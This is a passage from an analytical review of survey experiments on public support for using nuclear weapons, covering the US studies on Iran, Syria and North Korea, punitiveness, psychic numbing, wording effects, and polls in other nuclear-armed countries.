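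The preventive attacks in this study aim at weapons, and the attacker expects civilian deaths but does not seek them. The relevant principle is therefore proportionality between the damage and the military aim, not noncombatant immunity, which was at issue in the Iran study. The results suggest that about a third of Americans would not apply proportionality to North Korea.

Comparing the studies gives some support to Preble's guess. In the Iran story, 55.6 per cent preferred a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 people, while in the North Korean story only 33 per cent preferred one that would kill 15,000. The stories differ in the country, the target, the alternative on offer and who struck first, so the gap cannot measure the effect of any one of them. It does show that the Iran figures depend on the extreme situation that Sagan and Valentino constructed, and so do not measure general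 support for using nuclear weapons.

### Why more people approve than choose

News coverage gave very different impressions of the North Korean study. Hot Air's *One-third of Americans would support a preemptive nuclear strike on North Korea* (2019) took its headline from the 33 per cent who preferred the strike, while Scoop's opinion column *Survey* opened with the half who would support it. Both figures came from the version of the story in which a nuclear strike would kill 15,000, and 50 per cent of its readers said they would approve if the government carried out the strike.

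Approval exceeded preference by 17 points in that case. In the Iran study, the gap was about 4 points for the nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 and about 12 for the one that would kill 2 million. So at least a fifth of the people who preferred to continue the invasion were still willing to back a president who killed 2 million civilians. The true share would be higher if some of those who preferred the attack disapproved of it. By the same calculation, at least a quarter of those who did not prefer the North Korean strike still approved of it.

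Approval also changed less than preference. When the number of Iranian deaths rose from 100,000 to 2 million, preference fell by about 8 points and approval barely moved. Sagan told a Harvard audience that the change in approval was statistically insignificant but that he found it "politically, I think, very significant" that people had not turned away (The Harvard Crimson, 2017).

Part of the gap may reflect citizens' tendency to support their leaders at the start of a war, which political scientists call the rally-round-the-flag effect. Some respondents may also have trusted the president to know more than a short news story could tell them. Others may have had only a mild preference. Someone who slightly prefers the invasion to the bomb can consistently approve of either, and in that case the gap reflects how close the two options seemed, not deference to the president.

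Ramsay and Gallagher (2026), in *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag*, reviewed American polls from the first phase of the war with Iran, in March and April 2026, which was fought with conventional weapons only. Support for the war approached 50 per cent in some early polls but never reached a majority, and it fell after the first week. Most Americans said that the United States and Israel had attacked before exhausting diplomacy. In Sagan and Valentino's story, Iran had killed more than two thousand Americans before the war began, so respondents had a much stronger reason to support the president. Leaders cannot count on extra approval just for acting, and a president who used nuclear weapons in a war that many people already thought unnecessary might get less than 59 per cent approval.

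In The National Interest, Zachary Keck concludes from the approval figures that the country needs far-sighted leaders, because the public seems willing to follow them into choices it would not have made itself. Preference figures may be a better guide to what the public would demand before a decision, when citizens might press a reluctant president to use the bomb or a willing one to hold back. Even by that measure, about 48 per cent favoured a strike that would kill 2 million people, which would put a great deal of pressure on a president to make the wrong choice.

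### What the results mean for the taboo

Schwartz (2024), in *International Security*, divides scholars into nuclear norm optimists, who believe that support for nuclear use is low among both the public and policymakers, and nuclear norm pessimists, who deny that a strong norm against nuclear use exists. Sagan and Valentino, on the pessimist side, write that most Americans have absorbed neither the nuclear taboo nor a strong rule against attacking civilians. Pessimists also cite results from similar studies in other countries.

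Optimists can reply that the taboo was never mainly a theory about mass opinion, and that American leaders often worried about foreign opinion. The MIT Press Reader's *What Public Opinion Says About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* quotes two examples. General Matthew Ridgway, who became NATO's supreme commander in Europe, warned that using the weapons would revolt "free world opinion" and might leave the United States friendless. President Richard Nixon said that the uproar at home and abroad over using them in Vietnam would have damaged American foreign policy everywhere. A survey of Americans cannot measure allied anger, which might be enough on its own to stop a president.

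Nixon did mention uproar at home, however, and the experiments suggest that he would have less of it to fear today if the enemy had attacked first and a nuclear strike would save many American soldiers. His remark also shows why these results may matter less than they appear to. Presidents act on how they expect the public to react, so if they continue to believe that voters would be horrified, that belief will restrain them whether or not it is true. A president who had read the surveys, though, might feel freer to use nuclear weapons.

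A related objection is that respondents never had to raise the idea of a nuclear strike themselves. In the Syrian and Iranian stories, a strike is already among the president's options, and in the Iranian one the country's most senior officers have put it there. If the taboo works mainly by keeping such plans from reaching the president, then the experiments begin at a point where it has already failed. The taboo may sometimes work that way. But leaders have considered nuclear use in many crises, as Paul points out, so such plans do reach them. The decision then depends on the people involved and on what they think they could defend in public.

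Charli Carpenter, who directs the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts, surveyed Americans after Trump returned to office and asked those who favoured limits on nuclear use what the limits should be. Among them, 62 per cent would allow nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear strike on Americans, and 33 per cent only against strictly military targets. According to UMass Amherst, Carpenter thinks the taboo on nuclear use "may actually be strengthening".

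Carpenter's results need not contradict the experiments. She asked people for a general rule, while Sagan and his co-authors asked about a particular emergency, and people often endorse a rule and then make exceptions to it. A person might tell Carpenter that nuclear weapons are for retaliation only, then choose a nuclear strike after reading that another 20,000 American soldiers may die in Iran. Americans may sincerely hold a norm against nuclear use and still abandon it in an emergency.

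Whether such a norm should be called a "taboo" is partly a dispute about words, but as far as the public is concerned, the pessimists have the better argument about how much protection it offers. Governments are likely to think seriously about using nuclear weapons only when they expect a large advantage, such as destroying a target that nothing else can destroy or shortening a war that would otherwise kill thousands of people. Under those conditions, support for using the bomb rose in the Syrian study and reached a majority in the Iranian one, so the norm is weakest when governments are most likely to consider nuclear use.

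The results count less against the weaker claim that people see nuclear weapons as different. In the Syria scenario, respondents strongly preferred conventional missiles when both weapons were equally likely to succeed, and in the Iran scenario, support for the attack was 11 points lower when it was described as nuclear. The type of weapon made little difference only in the North Korean study. The evidence that Americans believe in noncombatant immunity is weaker. The one direct test counted strongly against it, but that test used a single imaginary war against a widely disliked country, which is a narrow basis for a claim about what Americans believe in general.

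Scholars who accept these findings tend to look for restraints that do not depend on public feeling. Sagan has proposed that the United States adopt a principle of "nuclear necessity", under which it would never target civilian populations or use a nuclear weapon on a military target that advanced conventional weapons could destroy. This would have prohibited the attack on Mashhad and, in the version with equal odds of success, the nuclear strike on the Syrian laboratory. Schwartz (2024), in *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth*, wants stronger checks on the government's power to order a strike. In Carpenter's survey, 44 per cent of the people who favoured limits on nuclear use would require the president to get authorisation from someone else first.

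## Motives, wording and information that change the answers

Researchers who reused Sagan and Valentino's story about a war with Iran got very different results from theirs. In the original 2015 survey, just over 59 per cent of Americans approved of a nuclear attack on the city of Mashhad. In 2019, another team found 34 per cent approval using the same story. In 2024, when researchers varied the number of American soldiers at risk, the share who preferred the strike ranged from 14 to 50 per cent. Some of this variation comes from respondents' own beliefs about punishment, blame and loyalty, and the rest from the details of the story and the answer options.

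### Punishment at home and in war

*Virtuous violence from the war room to death row* (Slovic, Mertz and colleagues, 2020) is the source of the 2019 figure. It surveyed 444 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, was curious about a result in the original survey. Supporters of the death penalty for murder had been more than twice as likely as other people to approve of bombing Iran, although the death penalty has nothing to do with how to end a war.

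Slovic's team asked about the death penalty again and added three other domestic issues. Respondents scored one point each for favouring the execution of convicted murderers, approving of the immigration raids then under way, thinking it more important to protect gun rights than to control guns, and supporting a law banning most abortions once a doctor can detect a fetal heartbeat. Fewer than 10 per cent of those who scored zero approved of the nuclear strike, compared with 66 per cent of those who scored four.

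Slovic calls the trait behind these answers punitiveness, which he described to Scientific American as "punishing people who you felt deserved it". The label fits views on the death penalty better than views on gun rights or abortion. Slovic and colleagues argue that all four positions involve a willingness to harm some people for what the supporter sees as the good of society. They concede that opponents of abortion may reject this description, and say that dropping the abortion question would not materially change their findings.

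A simpler explanation is that the index identifies Republicans. Republicans, conservatives and people who planned to vote for Donald Trump were all more than three times as likely as their opposites to approve of the strike. Voting intention alone accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in approval, and adding the index raised this to 27 per cent. So the index helps predict approval beyond party loyalty, but much less than the jump from 10 to 66 per cent suggests.

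A second survey, of 219 people, used a scenario without nuclear weapons. Iran had shot down an American surveillance plane and killed its pilot, and the United States was considering a conventional missile strike on the launch site that might kill 150 Iranians. The strike was supported by 36.5 per cent, and the same domestic opinions predicted support. The political scientist Peter Liberman had already reported a similar pattern in *An Eye for an Eye* (2006), which used support for the death penalty as a sign of a retributive outlook and linked it to American opinion on the Gulf wars of 1991 and 2003. Punitiveness therefore seems to predict support for military force in general. It helps identify who will favour a nuclear strike, but it cannot explain why anyone would treat nuclear weapons as different from other weapons.

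### Blame and moral approval

Slovic and colleagues borrow the phrase "virtuous violence" from Alan Fiske and Tage Rai, who argue that people commit violence because they believe it is morally right. Two of the survey's questions bear on this idea. One asked whether the strike on Mashhad would be ethical, and the other whether Iran's leaders, having started the war, would be morally responsible for the civilians killed in the strike. Among people who answered yes to both, 87 per cent approved of the strike. Thirty-eight per cent of Republicans held both views, compared with 6 per cent of Democrats.

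The survey also measured how close respondents felt to Iranians. To represent themselves and Iranians, respondents chose one of five pairs of circles, from fully separate to heavily overlapping. Of those who chose separate circles, 47 per cent approved of the strike, compared with 7 and 12 per cent of those who chose the two most overlapping pairs. Respondents also placed Iranians on a scale from 0 to 100, illustrated with drawings of human evolution, and only about half gave them 100. Those who gave a lower score were considerably more likely to approve of the strike.

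As in the original survey, people may have adopted some of these beliefs to justify the strike after choosing it. However, those who rated Iranians as less than fully human were also more likely to support the immigration raids, the death penalty and the abortion law, none of which concerns Iran. This suggests that many of them were generally inclined to see some groups as deserving harm, and that reading about the sunken aircraft carrier directed this inclination at Iranians.

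In *Greater Goods*, Brian Rathbun and Rachel Stein (2020) found that retribution, loyalty to one's own group and deference to authority were each associated with support for using nuclear weapons among the American public. Research in moral psychology finds that many people treat these values as moral duties, alongside concern for others' welfare. Rathbun and Stein conclude that respondents weigh several moral considerations against one another instead of setting morality aside. They argue that researchers on both sides of the debate have missed this by assuming that moral people care about everyone's welfare, and so that putting one's own country first must be amoral.

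This argument weakens one conclusion drawn from the earlier experiments. Press, Sagan and Valentino inferred from their Syrian study that moral concerns counted for less than military usefulness, because more people chose the nuclear strike when the conventional one was less likely to succeed. But someone who feels a duty to protect fellow citizens would also be more likely to support a strike that protects them better. The experiments are still strong evidence against an absolute public prohibition on nuclear use, but weaker evidence that people who approve of a strike are thinking only about advantage.

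Schwartz combines the idea of virtuous violence with bias towards one's own group to argue that officials are wrong to assume that allied publics would strongly disapprove of nuclear use. *From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud?* applies moral foundations theory, which Rathbun and Stein also use, to Russian opinion. In Slovic's later experiment with the Iran story, about 70 per cent of those who consistently chose the ground war considered their choice virtuous, as did about 65 per cent of those who chose a nuclear strike. Appeals to conscience alone therefore seem unlikely to change the minds of many who support a nuclear strike.

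### Varying the number of American deaths

That later experiment is the largest use of the Iran story so far. Slovic and his co-authors recruited 2,957 American adults through Prolific and published the results in June 2026 as *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* in the *Texas National Security Review*. The president again has to choose between a ground war, which the United States will eventually win, and dropping one nuclear weapon on Mashhad. In most versions, the strike prevents all further American military deaths.

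The researchers told different groups that continuing the ground war would kill 100, 1,000, 8,000, 20,000 or 40,000 Americans. They gave another group no figure and mentioned only political tension and public opposition to the war. They also told half of the respondents that the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians and the other half that it would kill 2 million. Each combination had about 200 respondents. The table gives the share who preferred the nuclear strike, calculated from the counts in the study's supplementary data.

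| American deaths expected in the ground war | Preferred a strike killing 100,000 (%) | Preferred a strike killing 2 million (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8 | 14.8 |
| 100 | 20.8 | 22.7 |
| 1,000 | 25.5 | 24.7 |
| 8,000 | 35.5 | 31.9 |
| 20,000 | 45.9 | 35.9 |
| 40,000 | 50.0 | 35.9 |

Support for the smaller strike rose by 29 points as expected American losses went from 100 to 40,000. Support for the larger strike rose by 13 points and stopped rising at 20,000. At 20,000 losses, the number also used in the original survey, support for the smaller strike was about 10 points lower than in that survey. The samples probably account for some of the difference, since Sagan and Valentino's was nationally representative and this one had roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, drawn from people who take surveys for pay. The changes from row to row are therefore more informative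 than any single figure.

Iranian deaths influenced respondents less than American deaths did. The two columns are almost the same until 8,000 American soldiers are at risk, although the larger strike kills twenty times as many people. The gap is bigger than chance would easily produce only in the last two rows, at about 10 and 14 points. Even when 100 American deaths were expected, more than a fifth of respondents chose to destroy a city. Those among them who chose the larger strike accepted 20,000 civilian deaths for every soldier saved.

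The researchers suggest that people compare the two death tolls as a ratio. Several respondents described their reasoning this way, including one who thought 100,000 foreign deaths acceptable to save 40,000 Americans but 2 million too many. The table supports the idea only partly. The ratio is 100 civilians per soldier whether the choice is between losing 1,000 soldiers and killing 100,000 civilians or between losing 20,000 soldiers and killing 2 million, yet support was 25.5 per cent in the smaller case and 35.9 per cent in the larger one. The number of Americans at risk seems to have mattered in itself, and the ratio mattered mainly when that number was high.

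Support was unexpectedly high even at 100 deaths, at 21 to 23 per cent, about 7 points more than when the story gave no figure. The researchers conclude that the prospect of even a few American deaths triggers support for nuclear use. That may be right, but this comparison is weaker than the others because the team surveyed the groups without a figure on 30 October 2024, about five weeks after the rest, and gave them a different reason to want the war over. The version with 100 deaths is also hard to believe, since it describes American troops who "continue to suffer heavy losses" against stiff resistance but predicts only 100 more deaths on the way to Tehran. Some respondents may have expected far more.

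The experiment also tested Sagan's suggestion that women support the bomb in this story because they want to protect soldiers. Women were more likely than men to choose the strike in all ten versions that gave a number of American deaths. The gap was widest for the smaller strike with 8,000 soldiers at risk, which 46 per cent of women and 26 per cent of men preferred. When the story did not mention American deaths, women were slightly less likely than men to choose the strike. That reversal is small enough to be chance, but the disappearance of the gap fits Sagan's explanation. Women who chose a strike were also more likely than men who did so to say they preferred it only slightly.

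### Psychic numbing

Psychic numbing is a reduced emotional response to suffering as the number of victims grows. One death can be very upsetting, but 100,001 deaths feel no worse than 100,000. Slovic and his co-authors connect this to prospect theory, an account of how people judge gains and losses, in which each additional loss weighs a little less than the one before.

As an illustration, suppose the felt weight of deaths grew with the square root of their number. The weight of 100,000 deaths would be about 316 and the weight of 2 million about 1,414, so a strike that killed twenty times as many people would feel only about four and a half times as bad. If an invasion would kill 8,000 soldiers, those deaths would have a weight of about 89, and a strike that prevented them all would reduce it to zero. If the invasion would kill 20,000 soldiers and a strike would cut that to 12,000, the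 weight would fall only from about 141 to about 110. Both strikes would save 8,000 soldiers, but the benefit of the second would feel a little over a third as large.

The team tested this second prediction by giving 484 people a version in which the strike would cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000, and comparing them with the groups for whom it would cut deaths from 8,000 to zero. As the theory implies, fewer people supported the strike that left 12,000 soldiers to die. But whatever people feel about large numbers, they might prefer the strike that saves everyone because it sounds like it would end the war, while one that leaves 12,000 soldiers to die sounds like a partial failure.

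The evidence for numbing to Iranian deaths is mixed. In the 2019 survey, 34.5 per cent approved of a strike that would kill 100,000 people and 33.9 per cent approved of one that would kill 2 million. Slovic and colleagues treat this as a sign of numbing, but with about 220 people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a real difference of 8 points. In the 2024 survey, approval was lower for the higher death toll when 20,000 or more soldiers were at risk. Still, a twentyfold increase in Iranian deaths never lowered support by more than about 14 points.

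Numbing is also only one explanation for a weak response to the death toll. Someone who thinks that no government should ever destroy a city will reject both strikes, and someone who places no value on Iranian lives will accept both. Neither answer depends on the number of deaths, so neither requires numbing. A group made up largely of such people would support the two strikes at nearly equal rates.

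### Two strikes side by side

If people struggle to judge a large number by itself, a second number for comparison should help. Later in the 2024 survey, the researchers told all respondents that the military had revised its plan and identified two possible targets in the city. A strike on one would kill 100,000 civilians, and a strike on the other 2 million. Respondents then chose again, this time among the ground war and the two strikes.

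| Respondents' choices, all levels of American losses combined (%) | First read about 100,000 deaths | First read about 2 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| First choice: the one strike on offer | 31.6 | 27.6 |
| Second choice: strike killing 100,000 | 28.2 | 34.9 |
| Second choice: strike killing 2 million | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Second choice: either strike | 32.2 | 40.0 |

Most people who had accepted 2 million deaths switched to the smaller strike when they could, which would save the same number of soldiers. But 169 people who had preferred the ground war to killing 2 million civilians now chose to kill 100,000. They were about one in five of those who had first chosen the ground war in that half of the sample. One of them wrote that the smaller strike was "kind of like a bargain".

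Slovic and his co-authors call this comparative evaluation, in which a terrible option becomes acceptable beside a worse one. Some of the change can be explained without it. A person can consistently think that 2 million deaths are too many to save some soldiers but 100,000 are not, and the first question gave that person no way to say so. This does not explain all of the change, because the two halves of the sample answered differently the second time, when they had the same three options. People who had first read about 2 million deaths were about 8 percentage points more likely to choose a nuclear strike than those who had first read about 100,000.

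The order in which people saw the same options changed how many of them were willing to use a nuclear weapon. The larger number may have made the smaller one look mild. Alternatively, many people in the other half had already rejected the smaller strike and may have been reluctant to reverse themselves. Both could be true, and a group that saw all three options from the start would help to separate the explanations.

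The researchers had also expected a decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive, as marketing studies have found with products. For people who had first considered only the smaller strike, the decoy was the strike on the second target, which killed more people for the same benefit. With this option available, 39 of them switched from the ground war to the smaller strike, but 36 switched the other way, some apparently because seeing two massacres side by side made them think harder about the victims. Adding the extreme option did not make this half of the sample more willing overall to use nuclear weapons.

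Another 45 people in that half moved up to the strike that would kill 2 million. Across both halves, about 4.5 per cent of respondents chose the larger strike even though the smaller one would save as many soldiers. Some may have thought that a bigger shock was more likely to make Iran surrender. Others wrote about finishing off the enemy, or denied that Iran had any civilians. These few people are the clearest cases of support for a strike as punishment. Punitive feelings may influence many more people, but most of them also wanted the killing to serve another purpose.

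*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* applies the result to real crises, in which officials would probably give a president several nuclear options of different sizes. An adviser who includes an extremely destructive option could make a smaller strike look moderate, intentionally or not. The paper recommends that the president's options always include real non-nuclear alternatives and that procedures require time for dissent.

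### How the story invites approval

The first question in the Iran experiments offered respondents a nuclear strike or a costly ground war. Slovic and colleagues used this design but criticised it for having no middle option such as negotiation. Support for the nuclear attack fell by about 15 points when respondents could instead accept a deal in which Iran's leader would give up power, which supports the criticism. Adding a smaller strike to the options raised support by about 12 points among people who had first read about 2 million deaths. The choice of options can therefore move the result by 10 or 15 points in either direction, even when the war described is the same.

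The labels on the answers also affect approval. Sagan and Valentino's approval question used a six-point scale with the middle four points unlabelled. Slovic and colleagues labelled every point, so anyone who chose the fourth or fifth had to select words saying that they approved. The team had tested both versions in earlier surveys in 2019, and more people approved when the middle points had no labels. The researchers think this may help explain why they found 34 per cent approval where Sagan and Valentino had found nearly 60. People may find it easier to mark a number than to say they approve of a nuclear attack on a city.

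They offer two other explanations, unrelated to wording. Tension with North Korea and the collapse of arms control treaties had put nuclear war in the news by 2019. Donald Trump had also replaced Barack Obama as president. The story did not name a president, but Democrats may have imagined Trump and approved less readily. A smaller share of Democrats did support the strike than in the original survey. Any of these causes could have lowered approval, and the surveys do not show how much each contributed.

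Several other features of the story make the strike look better than a real one would. The 2024 version states that one bomb will reduce American deaths to zero, and the answer that respondents select repeats this. No general could guarantee that, and Japan did not surrender after the first atomic bomb in 1945. The story leaves out fallout over other countries, the reactions of allies, and the chance that another nuclear power joins the war. Iran has also struck first, which gives every respondent a reason to be angry.

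However, the story may also have lowered support for the bomb, because it estimates how many Iranian civilians the bomb would kill but gives no estimate for the ground war. An army that fought its way to a large capital would probably kill many civilians too. Respondents who added up the deaths given in the story found that the invasion would kill far fewer people, and some chose it for that reason.

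The original stories do encourage approval, but that cannot fully explain people's answers. Every group in the 2024 survey read about the same attack on the carrier and chose between the same two options, yet support rose from 14 per cent when few American soldiers were at risk to 50 per cent when 40,000 were.

### Information about harm, retaliation and the law

Respondents who read the Iran story learn how many people would die but hardly anything about how. In a 2021 study, the political scientists Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells gave Americans more vivid information about what a nuclear attack does. According to the War Prevention Initiative's digest of the study, this lowered support for using nuclear weapons by making respondents more sympathetic to the victims and by making them think about what a nuclear strike could do to them and their own country.

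Fear for oneself and sympathy for the victims are hard to separate, because people may sympathise partly by imagining themselves in the victims' place. The distinction matters for the dispute between the taboo and the tradition of non-use. If fear produces much of the restraint, that restraint should weaken when the enemy cannot strike back, as in Sagan and Valentino's story, where Iran has no nuclear weapons. Sympathy should not depend on the enemy's arsenal. The result is still good evidence that the plain numbers in other experiments leave something out, as the idea of psychic numbing suggests.

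The effect varied among respondents. According to World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support*, Republicans were more likely to back the president's decision and to blame civilians in the country under attack. Respondents with military experience approved of conventional strikes more than others did and of nuclear strikes less, so they seem to distinguish more sharply between the two kinds of weapon. Punitiveness was associated with support for both.

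In 2020, Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery added the laws of war to the Iran scenario and concluded that Americans care more about protecting civilians than Sagan and Valentino's figures suggested. Respondents who only choose between an invasion and a bomb may not think about the law. In a real war, critics of the strike would raise it at once and the government would presumably argue that the strike was lawful, so a survey that reminds people only of the law is no more realistic than one that leaves it out.

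The same applies to vivid descriptions. A description of burned Iranian children would probably lower support for the strike, but an equally vivid description of dying American soldiers might raise it, and a public at war would see both. The 2024 survey suggests that the soldiers would influence many people more, since support responded more to American deaths than to Iranian ones. Studies that describe only one side's suffering show that opinion can change, but they are weaker evidence of where it would settle.

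### How much of the support is fixed

The 2024 survey used a longer, eight-question index of punitiveness. Four questions covered the same domestic issues as before, although the immigration question now asked about closing the southern border. The others asked whether respondents believed in Hell, whether some people deserve to suffer, whether Confederate monuments should stay in public places, and whether the country needs a mighty leader to destroy sinfulness. The researchers classed respondents as low in punitiveness if they endorsed none or one of these positions, medium if they endorsed two to four, and high if they endorsed five or more. The counts in the supplementary data can be used to compare the influence of punitiveness with that of the story. This table covers the strike that would kill 100,000 people.

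| American deaths expected | Low punitiveness: chose the strike (%) | Medium (%) | High (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 3 | 19 | 19 |
| 100 | 1 | 16 | 42 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 24 | 43 |
| 8,000 | 12 | 33 | 57 |
| 20,000 | 13 | 56 | 64 |
| 40,000 | 29 | 55 | 65 |

Each cell represents only 57 to 85 people, so any single figure could be off by about 10 points, but the most punitive respondents were clearly much more willing to use the bomb in almost every row. The story also mattered. Only 19 per cent of the most punitive respondents chose the bomb when the story did not mention American deaths, and a larger share of the least punitive chose to bomb Mashhad when it would save 40,000 soldiers.

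The index also accounts for most of the gap between the parties. Across all levels of American losses, 43.5 per cent of Republicans and 20.6 per cent of Democrats chose the smaller strike. Among highly punitive people, the figures were 46.9 and 46.7 per cent. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* concludes that the difference between the parties is more psychological than political. But opinions on guns, abortion, the border and Confederate monuments divide Republicans from Democrats, so comparing people with similar scores partly means comparing people with similar politics. The highly punitive group also included only 45 Democrats, too few for a precise comparison.

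Support for the smaller strike was about 46 points higher among people who said it was important to them that killing 100,000 was better than killing 2 million. It was about 23 points higher among people with high punitiveness than among those with low punitiveness, and about 10 points higher among women than men. The comparison of death tolls therefore seems to matter more than personal traits, but some of the 46 points must reflect people explaining a decision they had already made. Respondents were asked about the comparison after their final choice, and those who had just picked the smaller bomb had good reason to say that its smaller size mattered.

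Most respondents kept their basic position when they chose again. About 6 per cent of those who had first read about the strike that would kill 100,000 switched between the ground war and a nuclear strike, compared with about 16 per cent of those who had first read about 2 million deaths. Respondents made both choices in a single sitting, though, and a survey on another day might have found more movement. The strength of their preferences also varied with the number of soldiers at risk. When 100 were at risk, about six in ten of those who chose the ground war over the smaller strike preferred it strongly. When 40,000 were at risk, fewer than four in ten did, and about four in ten of those who chose the strike preferred it only slightly.

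The first table can be used to divide the public roughly into three groups, assuming that nobody becomes less willing to use the bomb as more soldiers are at risk. About 14 per cent would choose the strike that kills 100,000 civilians even when the story gives no number of American deaths. Half would refuse it even to save 40,000 soldiers. The remaining 36 per cent or so would decide based on how many Americans they expected to die. For the strike that kills 2 million, about 15 per cent would choose it in every version, 64 per cent would refuse it in every version, and 21 per cent would decide based on the number of American deaths.

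These shares apply to one scenario and one sample, and better information about the consequences or the offer of a peace deal would probably change them. Even so, enough people base their answer on the number of American deaths to raise support for a nuclear strike from a small minority to half of the sample. In a real war, those people would get their estimate of American losses mainly from the government, which might already have decided what it wanted to do.

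## Surveys outside the United States

Most survey experiments on nuclear use have sampled Americans, whose country is the only one to have used nuclear weapons in war. Other publics might be more cautious, or less cautious if their country borders a nuclear-armed rival. Researchers have now tested similar scenarios on people in Britain, France, Israel, China, India and Pakistan, and in 2023 one team surveyed people in 24 countries. In these studies, Americans look fairly typical of citizens of nuclear-armed states, and some other publics are more willing to accept nuclear use.

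### Britain, France and Israel

In *Kettles of Hawks*, Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) compared public opinion in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. They asked about a nuclear attack on a terrorist base, as *Atomic Aversion* had. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons and the British the least, while the French and the Americans fell in between and gave similar answers. But in all four countries, a majority or close to a majority would support nuclear use by their own government under some conditions.

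Support was higher when the nuclear strike would work better than a conventional one, and it fell as expected civilian deaths increased. Dill and colleagues distinguish between people who follow a rule regardless of the consequences and people who weigh them for each option. The answers suggest that many respondents weighed consequences, as many Americans had in the Syrian study.

In each country, people who valued compatriots' lives above foreigners' lives, and people who believed in retribution, were more likely to support a nuclear strike. Slovic's team had found a similar pattern among Americans. The four-country results suggest that the link between belief in retribution and support for nuclear use does not depend on American party politics.

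It is less clear why the British were more reluctant than the French. Both countries have small nuclear arsenals, belong to NATO and face much the same enemies, so those facts cannot explain the gap.

Pelopidas and Egeland (2023), in *Thinking about What People Think about Nuclear Weapons*, replied to the four-country study by asking why surveys on nuclear use contradict one another. They argue that different survey techniques reach different layers of opinion, and that each layer is real in its own way and worth studying for some purposes. In YouGov's Study of War, for example, 72 per cent of Britons said that countries with nuclear weapons should get rid of them, and 15 per cent said they should keep them. But 62 per cent wanted countries to disarm only if every other nuclear power did the same, and 10 per cent wanted them to disarm unilaterally.

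Someone can want every country to disarm and still support a nuclear strike while the weapons exist. The poll is the better guide to how Britons would react to a disarmament treaty, and the experiment to how they would react to a decision to strike, at least in circumstances like those in the story. Pelopidas and Egeland are right that neither figure is the true one. Their argument gives less support to the idea of a nuclear taboo, because people who hold an absolute prohibition should oppose nuclear use however they are asked, including in experiments.

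Doreen Horschig (2022) also studied Israelis, drawing on terror management theory, which holds that people who are reminded of their own death cling more tightly to their group and its values and become more hostile to outsiders. If the theory is right, fear could make a nuclear strike more attractive, whereas Koch and Wells thought that fear for one's own country had helped restrain their American respondents. Horschig describes considerable openness to nuclear use among Israelis in the online magazine Inkstick. Her sample included Israeli Arabs, whom most such studies leave out and who tend to be much more dovish about the use of force, but including them did not make the sample as a whole less open to nuclear use.

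Age may also affect opinion differently in Israel. Liran Harsgor's study of Israeli Jews' opinions between 1981 and 2019 found that since the early 2000s the young have become more hawkish than their elders about the conflict with the Palestinians (included in *Trigger Warning*, a digest of new research; Lewis 2024). In the United States, the young are the most critical of the bombing of Hiroshima. The questions differ, but the comparison is a reason not to expect nuclear restraint to grow everywhere as younger generations replace older ones.

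### China

Two surveys of the Chinese public seem to conflict. Naomi Egel and Lincoln Hines (2021), in *Chinese Views on Nuclear Weapons*, used an online survey and found a strong aversion to nuclear use. Changwook Ju and Joshua Byun (2024), in *Under No Circumstances?*, ran an experiment in mainland China and found that many people who disliked the idea of using nuclear weapons would still support their leaders' decision to use them. According to the abstract, which Lewis reprints, Ju and Byun think earlier studies misjudged how strongly the Chinese public would oppose nuclear use in a real war.

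The two results are compatible because Egel and Hines measured what people themselves want, while Ju and Byun measured what they would accept from their government. The same person could truthfully oppose nuclear use in the first survey and support the leadership's strike in the second. Americans show the same gap between preference and approval.

But the gap may mean something different in China. The government has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, so opposing first use means agreeing with official policy. Someone who simply follows the government would oppose a nuclear strike when asked about it in general and support one after hearing that the leaders had ordered it. Some respondents may also be reluctant to tell a stranger that they disapprove of a decision by China's leaders, even a hypothetical one. Ju and Byun's result is therefore good evidence that China's leaders would face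 little open opposition, but weaker evidence of what people would privately think.

A third survey casts some doubt on how strong the aversion is. For *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (2026), Lauren Sukin and colleagues asked people in 24 countries whether the use of nuclear weapons can be morally justified. Only 28 per cent of Chinese respondents strongly disagreed that it can, compared with 38 per cent of Americans and 44 per cent of the British. Most Chinese respondents disagreed at least somewhat, so the result fits a public that dislikes nuclear use but does not regard it as unthinkable. Such a public could easily come to accept nuclear use once the government had decided on it.

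### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and both claim Kashmir. In February 2019, after a militant group killed Indian paramilitaries there, India bombed a site inside Pakistan, the first time one nuclear-armed state had used air power against another. In May 2025, after attackers killed 26 civilians in Kashmir, the two countries exchanged strikes for four days.

Pakistan's conventional forces are weaker than India's, and it has built low-yield nuclear weapons to make up for this. Analysts usually define low-yield weapons as those with an explosive power of 10 kilotons or less. The Hiroshima bomb had an explosive power of 15 kilotons. The Pakistani military reasons that India will find a threat to use a small weapon on the battlefield more believable than a threat to destroy a city.

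In an experiment run in early 2023 and published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in 2026, political scientists tested how Indians and Pakistanis might respond to a low-yield nuclear strike. Gallup Pakistan interviewed 2,000 adults at home, and the Indian firm CVoter interviewed 4,155 by telephone in eleven languages. Respondents heard that the rival country had attacked one of their military bases in Kashmir, that their army had fought back, and that the rival had then struck another base in their country's heartland. The second strike used a conventional weapon in one version and a low-yield nuclear weapon in the other, and it killed the same number of people in both.

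Respondents then chose how their country should respond. One group could choose between a conventional strike and a low-yield nuclear strike that would kill the same number of people. In that group, 59.2 per cent of Indians and 60.9 per cent of Pakistanis chose the nuclear strike. The researchers had predicted the opposite. In the Syrian study, about four in five Americans had chosen the conventional weapon when the two were equally effective, although that scenario did not involve a recent attack on the United States.

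Other groups could also choose a high-yield nuclear strike, which would kill several times as many people. The table shows the researchers' estimates for these respondents.

| Respondents | Rival's strike | Chose conventional (%) | Chose low-yield nuclear (%) | Chose high-yield nuclear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistanis | Conventional | 51 | 38 | 12 |
| Pakistanis | Low-yield nuclear | 24 | 45 | 31 |
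| Indians | Either kind | about 30 | about 40 | 28–32 |

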